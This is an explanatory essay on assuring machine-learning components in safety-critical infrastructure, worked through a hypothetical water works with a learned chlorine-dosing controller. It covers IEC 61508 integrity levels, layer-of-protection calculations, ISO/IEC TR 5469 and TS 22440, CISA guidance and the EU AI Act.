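# Can machine learning be trusted in safety-critical infrastructure without formal guarantees?

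## What a learned component is, and what it would mean to trust one

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a modern society cannot lose for long without serious harm, such as power, water, transport and communications. In the United States, the term goes back to a presidential directive. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* summarises the directive as covering systems, networks and assets whose loss would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety. About 80 percent of US owners and operators are private companies. They run their plants through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a pump controller, a railway signalling computer or the screens in a grid control room.

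Programmers have traditionally written out the behaviour of these devices as rules. In a learned component, the behaviour comes from data instead. In machine learning, engineers pick a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, and run an algorithm that changes the numbers until the outputs closely fit recorded examples. Nobody writes the rule that links input to output, and usually nobody can prove that the resulting link is right. Infrastructure engineers have used some forms of machine learning for many years, but more now depends on it. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge that adoption in US infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

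### A water works as an example

In a hypothetical example, a water works draws from a river and supplies a town. After filtration, a pump adds chlorine to kill the remaining bacteria and viruses. The water then stands in a contact tank while the chlorine acts, and a sensor at the outlet measures the residual, which is the chlorine still free in the water. The right dose changes from hour to hour because warm or dirty water uses up chlorine faster. Every few minutes, a learned controller takes in the flow, temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and residual, and sets the pump rate. An operator watches the same readings on a screen and can take over by hand.

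An automatic shut-off backs up both the controller and the operator. It is a simple device with written rules and no learned part. If the chlorine residual leaves a fixed range, the device stops the dosing pump and closes the valve to the town. It has to close the valve too, because otherwise the works would keep sending out water that hasn't been disinfected. The controller, operator and shut-off all depend on the same sensor.

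South Korea's state water company, K-water, runs plants much like this one. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, explains that operators used to compare laboratory tests with a reference table and set the dose by hand, taking more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Software now sorts the incoming water into ten types, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rain, high turbidity and algae, and recalculates the dose every one to five minutes. Engineers fitted the models using one to three years of records. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the Hwaseong plant, confirms that AI runs the inlet valves and chemical dosing there (AWWA, 2025). A summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the calculated doses as minimal. K-water extended the system from Hwaseong to 43 plants. The United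 States took this step more recently. *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (Water Online, August 2026) announces a full-scale trial of learned disinfection control at a water reclamation plant.

Shin puts the saving on chemicals and disinfection at $1.94 million a year and promises "zero human error", but neither is a measure of safety. Taking the person out of the dosing removes that person's errors by definition. The important figure is how often the model itself makes errors, which Shin does not give.

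### What the words mean

A hazard is a potential source of harm, which includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. At the works, the hazard is water that leaves with far too much chlorine or too little to kill pathogens. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to harm if nothing else stops it. A controller that freezes at a suitable dose and raises an alarm has failed, but not yet dangerously. If it halves the dose during a storm, the failure is dangerous even if the operator notices in time.

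*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It counts a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

Assurance is the work of showing that a system is trustworthy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Because confidence holds only within that scope, grounds that suffice for a system treating river water in an ordinary year may not suffice after a chemical spill. How much confidence is sufficient depends on what is at stake. Everyday trust is a poor substitute for assurance. Goodloe, in *Assuring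 Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, remarks that people often misplace their trust, and that a safety-critical system needs above all to be trustworthy.

A formal guarantee is the strongest kind of ground. It is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. If the component computes an output y = f(x), the set of inputs is D and the property is φ, the proof establishes that

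for all x in D, if y = f(x), then φ(x, y) is true.

For the dosing controller, D might contain every combination of readings within the normal ranges, and φ might be "the pump rate stays below a fixed maximum". Testing checks some of these combinations, while a proof covers all of them. The proof does not cover readings outside D, and this φ concerns only the pump rate, not the state of the water. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 percent guarantee given its assumptions, and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the most advanced AI systems. A dosing controller is far smaller than those systems, so a proof may be possible.

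### Where operators use learned components now

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's computers by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places established and potential uses of AI on that scale.

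| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and other devices in contact with the process | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early detection of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
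| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide records and operations support | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company systems outside the plant's control network | Language models and software agents for workflow; analysis of threats and performance |

Predictive models are the most common kind at the levels near the equipment, while large language models are mostly used in the business networks. Other sectors show a similar spread. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions utilities that use AI to balance electrical load and transport systems that use it to coordinate traffic.

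A component's role matters more for safety than its level. A component that advises a person, such as a maintenance forecast, can do harm only if someone acts on bad advice or relies on a warning that never comes. Having a person decide gives some protection, but less over time, because an operator who has accepted a thousand recommended doses without a change is unlikely to check the next one carefully. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

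A component that controls equipment, such as the learned controller at the works, ordinarily acts without human involvement. CISA urges caution with such components because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The most demanding role is the last safeguard, which has to act when everything else has failed. It may sit idle for years, so a fault can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Aircraft collision avoidance is one such role, and Goodloe considers one collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu, a promising application of machine learning because engineers already know how to state what it should do. The usual advice is more conservative. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a learned sensor but keeps machine learning out of the guards around it, on the grounds that the guards need more assurance than the part they monitor and that learning could make their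 behaviour unverifiable. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. At the example works, the last safeguard is the shut-off, whose rules an engineer can read.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Engineers assure the shut-off by a long-established method. They first analyse the hazards and derive requirements from them, for instance that no water may leave the works when the residual is outside the band. Before writing the code, they refine each requirement into a specification precise enough to test, which Goodloe calls an actionable specification. Its general form is that if a condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program will finish in a state where φ is true.

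At every step they keep a record that links each piece of the design to a requirement. Tracing these links in both directions reveals missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and behaviour that nobody asked for, where code has no requirement.

Tests then follow the same links, and engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Civil aviation requires the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for its most critical software. Every decision in the code must take each possible outcome, every condition inside it must be both true and false, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If the shut-off's rule is "if the residual is too high or too low, close the valve", three tests are enough: a normal reading, a high one and a low one. An assessor can then say what the rule does, why it is there and that the tests have covered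 every branch.

### What breaks when the behaviour comes from data

The learned controller contains nothing equivalent to that rule. An optimisation algorithm set its parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". An assessor can still compute coverage, but the number loses its meaning. In a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, tests that activate every unit are easy to choose and establish very little. Several of K-water's models are decision trees and combinations of them, which do have branches to cover, but no document states what dose each branch should give.

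This difficulty is worse for some tasks than for others. Goodloe's example of a hopeless case is a classifier of bird pictures, since nobody can write down what makes a picture show a hummingbird. Dosing is easier to specify. No one can state the right dose for every combination of readings (otherwise there would be little need to learn it), but anyone can state the required result, which is a residual inside the band. The works as a whole therefore has a usable specification, even though the model inside it does not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make a similar point in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they complain that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think assurance requires.

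The training data have to serve as the specification for the model itself. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that an input between two recorded cases should get a response between the two recorded responses. This smoothness assumption is often reasonable for chlorine demand, but it is a claim about physical behaviour, and fitting the data does not establish it. An accurate model also does not necessarily follow the chemistry. Water Online (2023), summarising a research team's work on one year of plant data, reports that machine learning models can depend on correlations "that may or may not have a physical basis".

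Models do worst in rare conditions, because training reduces the average error and so tends to trade accuracy on unusual cases for accuracy on common ones. If a violent storm sent exceptionally dirty water into the works for six hours, it would account for only 72 of the 105,120 records in a year of five-minute readings, or less than 0.07 percent. A model could get all 72 wrong and still be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though the town most needs the right dose during the storm. K-water's separate models for heavy rain and algae are a sensible response, because each is fitted to one rare condition. However, they do not create more storm records, and they help only if the software recognises storm water when it arrives.

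To show the size of the problem, the National Academies compare image recognition, where a 5 percent error rate on a standard test counts as excellent, with critical subsystems, which must have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first rate is for wrong answers per picture and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem, and neither describes a dosing controller. But the rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, so even a loose comparison shows a large gap, and the committee's judgement that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it is hard to dispute.

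The data that reach a component in use can also differ from the data engineers used to train or test it, which is called distribution shift. The records may never have covered part of the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the component is approved to run, or engineers may have filled the gaps with simulations that differ from the real river. The mix of conditions may also change. If storms become more frequent and the model performs worst in storms, its error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. CISA also lists changes to the production process, which would include a new filter or a different sensor at the works, among the causes of falling accuracy.

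Conventional rules can also fail in unforeseen conditions, but an engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do there. A learned controller outputs a dose for unfamiliar water just as it does for familiar water, with no sign that it is extrapolating. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but detectors are imperfect too. The National Academies observe that estimates of a detector's accuracy assume that the novel inputs used in testing are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

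### Three answers

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what an operator should do. Some would require proof, letting a learned component act on a dangerous process only with a guarantee of the kind described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which a verifier shows that the system meets a safety specification within a stated model of the world. Others would accept test results and operating records instead of proof, provided that the evidence is stronger where the possible harm is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), would confine the component behind simpler and better understood safeguards, so that the safety of the whole system requires little trust in the learned part.

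## How to set the level of safety a learned component must reach

All three camps need a safety target before they can judge a particular controller. The target depends on how much harm the whole plant could do and what else protects against that harm, so engineers cannot set it by studying the controller alone. They set it using functional safety, the discipline concerned with the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its main standard is IEC 61508, which comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission and which many industries have adapted.

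The National Academies set out a process in which engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, choose safeguards, and only then specify what each part must achieve. Design, testing and maintenance follow. Engineers working with a learned component may be tempted to start instead from a trained model with a good accuracy score, and even guidance on AI can assume the early steps are already done. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car industry's guidance on machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. That assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves while a driver stands ready to take over.

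### Finding the hazards

A common technique is the hazard and operability study, in which analysts take each quantity in the plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. At the example works, asking this about chlorine identifies the two familiar hazards, an overdose and an underdose. Asking it about the water itself identifies another hazard, because hospitals and fire crews go without if no water leaves the works. The shut-off can cause this by operating as designed.

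Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with how each part can fail and tracing the consequences. For the learned controller, those failures would include a frozen output, a wrong dose in unfamiliar water, and a dose that swings up and down as the controller reacts to its own earlier corrections. The National Academies warn that controllers that learn by trial and error, especially those built on neural networks, can become unstable in this last way.

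Some hazards need no reliability target because engineers can design them out. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the users. If the dosing pump is too small to deliver a harmful dose even when the flow is at its lowest, it cannot cause an overdose, whatever the controller does. The rest of the calculation applies to hazards that remain after this step.

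### Setting a tolerable frequency

Someone must then decide how often each remaining hazard may lead to harm. TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art, so the tolerable level can fall as technology improves. It names several rules for setting that level. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the risk a system adds for any one person against the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

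A learned controller that takes over from people can be compared with them, which makes GAMAB look attractive, but the comparison requires a figure for how often hand dosing went badly wrong. If it never did in thirty years, nobody can tell from the records whether to expect such a failure once in a century or once in ten thousand years.

In the example, the tolerable frequency of an overdose at one plant is 2×10^-5 a year, or once in 50,000 years. This figure is illustrative, not a recommendation. If K-water applied it to each of its 43 plants, it could expect an overdose at one of them about once in 1,160 years. A company with many plants may want a stricter limit for each, particularly if they all run the same model and could all have the same fault. The example also applies the whole limit to overdoses that begin with the controller. In a real plant, the limit would also have to cover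 overdoses caused by faulty pumps and wrong chemical deliveries.

### Crediting the protection layers

Not every dangerous failure ends in harm, because a protection layer may stop it. Layer-of-protection analysis takes this into account by multiplication. If a component fails dangerously f times a year, and the layers behind it fail to stop the event with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, harm occurs at a rate of

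F = f × p1 × p2 × …

F must not exceed the tolerable frequency. The analyst fills in every term except one, then solves the equation for the target that the remaining part must meet. The analyst can credit a layer only if it can stop this particular event by itself, works independently of the failure that started the event and of the other layers, and can be inspected and tested. A sign on the wall or an operator who has no time to act does not qualify.

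IEC 61508 expresses the resulting targets as four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range. For a function that rarely has to act (no more than once a year, by the standard's definition), the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the bands in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The last column of the table below converts the hourly rates into years.

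| Level | Rarely used: probability of failure on demand | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Continuous: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years |

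Strictly, a SIL applies to a safety function, such as "stop the pump and close the valve when the residual leaves the band", not to a piece of hardware or software. It also determines how engineers must develop and check the function, with stricter methods required at higher levels.

### The targets at the water works

Suppose the learned controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the operator catches nine of these failures in ten. The shut-off then has to act 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, once in a century. To keep overdoses at or below 2×10^-5 a year, it may fail on at most

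2×10^-5 ÷ 0.01 = 2×10^-3

of those demands, or one in 500. That is in the SIL 2 band. The number matters more than the band, though. A shut-off that failed on 9×10^-3 of demands would also be SIL 2, but it would allow overdoses four and a half times as often as the owner considers tolerable.

Without the shut-off, the operator still catches nine failures in ten, so the controller may fail dangerously at most 2×10^-5 ÷ 0.1 = 2×10^-4 times a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 2.3×10^-8 an hour, or SIL 3. The controller would have to be 500 times more reliable than the example assumes, even though the hazard is the same.

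| What stands behind the controller | Part that must meet the target | Target | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and shut-off | Shut-off | 2×10^-3 per demand | SIL 2 |
| Shut-off only | Shut-off | 2×10^-4 per demand | SIL 3 |
| Operator only | Controller | 2×10^-4 a year (2.3×10^-8 an hour) | SIL 3 |
| Nothing | Controller | 2×10^-5 a year (2.3×10^-9 an hour) | SIL 4 |

The assumed 0.1 failures a year is about 1.1×10^-5 an hour, slightly too high even for SIL 1. The example deliberately uses this rate because IEC 61508 does not let the owner of an ordinary control system, one not built and assessed as a safety system, claim fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures an hour. Even a very good learned controller could therefore claim a rate only slightly lower than the example's, unless its developers met the standard's full requirements.

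### What makes the target stricter

The same arithmetic shows why some uses require more reliability than others. The more severe a harm is, the less often it can be tolerated. An overdose that makes the water taste unpleasant may be acceptable every few years, but one that poisons people is not. One controller can cause both, as well as an underdose, so each hazard needs its own calculation, and the controller has to meet the strictest resulting requirement.

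A component's authority, meaning how far it can move the plant without approval, determines how many of its errors are dangerous. A controller that can only adjust the dose slightly around a value calculated from a written formula can make many mistakes without hurting anyone, but one that can run the pump anywhere from zero to full speed lacks that protection.

Harm that develops quickly can remove a layer of protection. The operator at the works counts as a layer only if the residual takes longer to climb from a noticeable level to a harmful one than the operator needs to see it, understand it and act. At K-water, operators used to need more than 30 minutes to do this. If a harmful dose could develop in ten, the "operator only" row of the table would not apply and the controller would have to meet the SIL 4 target. Irreversible harm has a similar effect because the works cannot count on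 recovery. Draining an overdosed contact tank, for example, does not help people who have already drunk the water.

### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

Even with a target set, an engineer may have no accepted method for showing that a learned component meets it. According to TR 5469, the established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 sorts cases by the role of the AI and by how far existing methods apply to the technology. The table adds examples from the water works to its six usage levels. The full text is also available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

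| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, where it can make decisions automatically | The learned controller with no shut-off behind it |
| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses wear in the shut-off valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps engineers write the shut-off's logic |
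| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps them design an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned controller with the shut-off behind it |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate model that forecasts chemical purchases |

The technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. This may include a simple linear formula, or a learned model small enough for people to analyse and verify after training. Class II technology does not fully fit the standards, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that close the gap. No known methods close it for Class III. A single component can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the software libraries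 that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. Decision trees, which K-water uses, are not automatically Class I, because real ones can quickly grow too complex for anyone to follow.

At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs the extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for any technology. The scheme restricts levels A1 to C to models that learn only before deployment. A dosing controller that kept retraining on live data would fall outside the scheme unless engineers could isolate the controller completely from the safety function.

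The controller with a shut-off seems to belong in level C, because TR 5469's example for this level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. But according to a note, level C includes techniques whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk, whereas the calculation above depends on the controller failing no more than 0.1 times a year. If it failed once a year, the shut-off would face ten times as many demands and the works would miss its target. To justify claiming level C, an engineer should give the shut-off enough margin that the works would still meet its target if the controller failed more often than estimated.

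The report treats this kind of redesign as a legitimate response to a shortage of evidence. If engineers cannot assemble enough test cases with known correct answers, they can separate the hazard from the learned part. The use then becomes level C, which moves it from the third row of the targets table to the first.

It also says that engineers should check, for every hazardous scenario in the analysis, that the data sets contain it, that the test data cover its reasonable variations, that there are enough varied examples, and that small expected changes in the input do not greatly change the result. At the works, "storm water" would need its own entry and record count.

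### The successor, TS 22440

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will set them. The need for requirements was clear before TR 5469 came out. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. BSI, the British standards body, says this gap makes it hard for industries to adopt AI in safety-critical systems.

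ISO/IEC registered the first part of the series, which sets requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to the German project notice, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The second part gives guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes it as applying to all AI technologies, with specific detail on machine learning and some on how security threats affect safety. The third part contains worked applications, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A joint working group of experts in AI and functional safety is drafting the series. All parts cover the same three situations as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against AI, and AI as a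 tool for developing safety functions.

The specification was still a draft at the end of June 2026, when the consultancy Reynolds & Moore advertised a briefing by a voting member of the working group. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026) says that the content may change, so a buyer who asks a supplier for "compliance with TS 22440" based on a draft may find that the requirements later differ.

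Kindermann (2025), a contributor to the work, heads functional safety at a German maker of industrial sensors. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, he writes that the work is about bringing an AI audience requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid. He notes that some people would regulate only lightly any risk reduction below SIL 1, the range that includes the example's controller. But he is wary of developers who "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves well.

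Chambers (2025), who has spent 50 years engineering safety-critical systems, replied in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that such standards are "fruitless" for self-driving cars because nobody fully understands how the systems work. He argued that the best way to reach SIL 4 is to remove the AI. His argument is strongest where the learned component does a job that no simple device could do, such as recognising a pedestrian. At a water works, engineers can follow his advice and still keep the learned controller by assigning the demanding safety target to the shut-off.

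### Where the calculation goes wrong

The multiplication in layer-of-protection analysis is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the right figure for each layer is the probability that it fails *given that* the earlier ones have failed, which can be much higher. Suppose the controller fails mostly in storms, when the operator is also dealing with blocked screens and a dozen other alarms, so the operator catches only half the failures. The shut-off then faces 0.05 demands a year, and its target tightens to 4×10^-4, which is SIL 3. The sensor shared by the controller, operator and shut-off is a worse problem, because one false reading can make all three fail at once.

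Adding a second model does not give much independence either. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people separately write versions of the same program. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the data found that a vote among three versions was five to nine times better than a single version, a much smaller gain than three independent versions would give. Two dosing models trained on the same plant records would share every gap in those records, so they probably deserve even less credit.

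People can also create the failure they are supposed to catch. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't see why the car is going so slowly, and takes over. Similarly, an operator might override a correct high dose because the water on the screen still looks clean. An estimate of the operator's value should subtract these cases from the nine in ten.

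Another error is to treat average accuracy as a failure rate. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the controller would get about 105 of its 105,120 doses a year wrong. That figure can't be compared directly with the limit of 0.0002 dangerous failures a year when there is no shut-off, because not every wrong dose is a dangerous failure. A single wrong dose may do no harm once it mixes into the contact tank, but an hour of wrong doses in a row could be one dangerous failure. To get from accuracy to a failure rate, an engineer has to know which errors are dangerous, whether they cluster and how long they last. TR 5469 says more generally that a single metric discards information and can hide safety problems, and it advises developers to look separately at the errors that matter for safety.

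The hardest error to spot is omitting a hazard that the new function itself creates. Daniels and Tudor explain that in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software met its requirements, but those requirements made it push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway partly because its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered weight. This condition protects against deployment in the air, but that day it delayed braking on the ground. At the works, the analysts should ask what the learned controller and its shut-off can do that hand dosing could not. For example, the controller could make the dose oscillate every few minutes, or the shut-off could cut the town's water supply during a fire.

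### Whether numbers suit design faults at all

Valves stick because they wear, and records from thousands of similar valves give a reasonable estimate of how often. Software does not wear, and its faults are systematic, which means that they have a definite cause and remain until someone changes the design. The faults of a trained model with fixed parameters are also systematic, since the same readings normally produce the same dose, whether right or wrong. Some engineers therefore reject the idea of a failure rate for such a component. The standards disagree on this. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508 accepts statistical methods for software, while DO-178C, the civil aviation standard, says that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate.

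Ladkin and Littlewood give the best-known defence of the numbers, which Daniels and Tudor quote and dispute. They argue that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise, so the failures look random to an observer. At the works, the model may always underdose in some combination of cold, cloudy and acidic water, but when that water arrives depends on the weather.

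Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual mathematics requires the chance of success to be the same on every run, which is rarely true. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will work 65,535 times and then fail with certainty. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. They would instead use formal methods wherever feasible, backed up by testing and simulation.

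The objection affects some parts of the works more than others. Daniels and Tudor allow that the constant-probability assumption may hold for a software interlock with simple logic and no memory, and the shut-off fits that description fairly well. A controller that keeps no memory of earlier runs also avoids the counter problem, but not the leap-day problem, because its failure rate depends on the river as much as on the model. Suppose all of its 0.1 failures a year come from one severe storm a year, with a one in ten chance of failure each time. If the climate changes to bring three such storms a year, the failure rate rises to 0.3 a year and the shut-off's target tightens from 2×10^-3 (SIL 2) to about 6.7×10^-4 (SIL 3), even though the equipment has not changed.

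Civil aviation prescribes how software developers must work instead of relying on failure rates for the software. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that this falls far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that in the nearly 30 years since then, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to carry out its requirements. That record is impressive, but it covers code that implements written requirements, so it gives little reassurance about a learned controller.

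Without numbers, the owner of the works could not tell whether the shut-off is good enough, since that depends on how often it must act. TR 5469 recommends that, where proof is impossible, engineers derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system and justify them. Whether testing can ever show that a component meets such a rate is a separate question. Even someone who doubts that it can may use the rate as a limit on how often the controller can fail dangerously before the risk from the plant becomes intolerable. If the shut-off fails on only 2×10^-4 of demands, the controller can fail dangerously once a year, ten times as often as assumed, and the works will still meet its target. It makes sense to put the safety margin in the shut-off, because an engineer can defend its failure rate.

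## What regulators and standards require in each sector

Who must accept a learned component's failure rate varies by sector. A nuclear regulator can examine a reactor's protection system before the plant may use it, while the owner of a water works may be the only one who reviews a new dosing controller. No regulator of water, power, nuclear, rail or air traffic makes formal proof a general condition for approving a learned component. Rail comes closest, because its software standard strongly recommends formal proof at the highest safety levels.

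### Water, and the guidance for operational technology

American water law regulates water quality but not the controller, so the limits are the same whether a learned controller or a person sets the dose. Under federal rules, a plant that treats river water may not let the disinfectant residual at its outlet stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours, and chlorine in the network may not average more than 4 milligrams per litre over a year. Most states enforce these limits themselves and review plans for substantial changes to a plant. The limits are a poor early warning, since six hours of water at 100 milligrams per litre, far above any acceptable level, would raise a true annual average by less than 0.07 milligrams per litre.

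In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary joint guidance that covers the controller itself. They advise owners to ask first whether the plant needs AI at all, and to consider established techniques before more complex ones. At the works, the obvious alternative is a conventional controller that doses in proportion to the flow and uses the residual to correct itself. If that keeps the residual inside the band during storms, the owner has little reason to choose a controller that is harder to assure.

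CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and because a model can invent plausible but false information. Developers also usually build randomness into language models, so the same readings could produce different answers. A dosing model with fixed parameters gives the same answer for the same readings, and the guidance doesn't rule it out, but the doubt about reliability applies to it too.

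CISA also tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This would be hard to follow literally at the works, where the controller sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 a day, too many for an operator to check carefully. For AI that updates control logic, CISA offers a more practical version, which is to add points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. The controller could then act alone within a narrow range and need an operator's approval outside it. To use the second trigger, the works would have to buy another sensor, which would also make it less dependent on the one that the controller, operator and shut-off now share.

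In the testing sequence CISA describes, operators start with quick, simplified tests on equipment set aside for the purpose, then use realistic non-production systems that include real hardware. They move the component into the live plant for further tests only after completing these stages. Virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling. Those effects do need modelling in chlorine dosing, because chlorine takes time to react and earlier doses affect the controller's later readings.

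CISA also advises that every AI-enabled process be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching. The plant's safety and incident procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail, including how staff will bypass or replace it. A flow-proportional controller that takes over when the residual nears the edge of the band would satisfy this advice. The shut-off at the works doesn't, because it stops the supply instead of continuing treatment by other means.

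Many utilities will buy a machine-learning component without seeing how the supplier built it. CISA recommends contracts that require the supplier to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off. It also suggests that buyers ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection.

The guidance sets no target failure rate for the controller and does not mention formal proof. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure.

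The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans more detailed guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a profile that will apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure and address the sector's need for deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. One of its eight examples of helpful features is "verifiable performance guarantees" for AI that predicts and maintains system stability. American guidance for infrastructure rarely mentions guarantees, and this example is not a requirement. NIST (2026) invited operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, but no draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December 2026.

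### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI systems themselves as well as their results. Its AI Act covers most industries and places its heaviest continuing duties on high-risk uses. The Act has two ways of classifying a system as high-risk, one of which is the list of uses in Annex III. That list includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

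It is not obvious whether the dosing controller is a safety component. The definition adopted in 2024 covers any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, and the controller meets the second test. However, a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect the system or people but that the system does not need in order to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that description, a learned alarm would count, but a controller that the works relies on to treat water might not. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the 2026 amendments include "scope clarifications", so an owner should settle the question using the amended text. Until then, it is prudent to plan as if the controller were high-risk.

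The provider of a high-risk system is whoever develops it or puts it on the market under their own name. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign competent people to oversee it. A plant that trains its own controller has both sets of duties.

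The Act is legally binding but does not require formal proof. Although it labels infrastructure systems "high-risk", providers normally assess their own compliance and do not need an outside body's approval before use.

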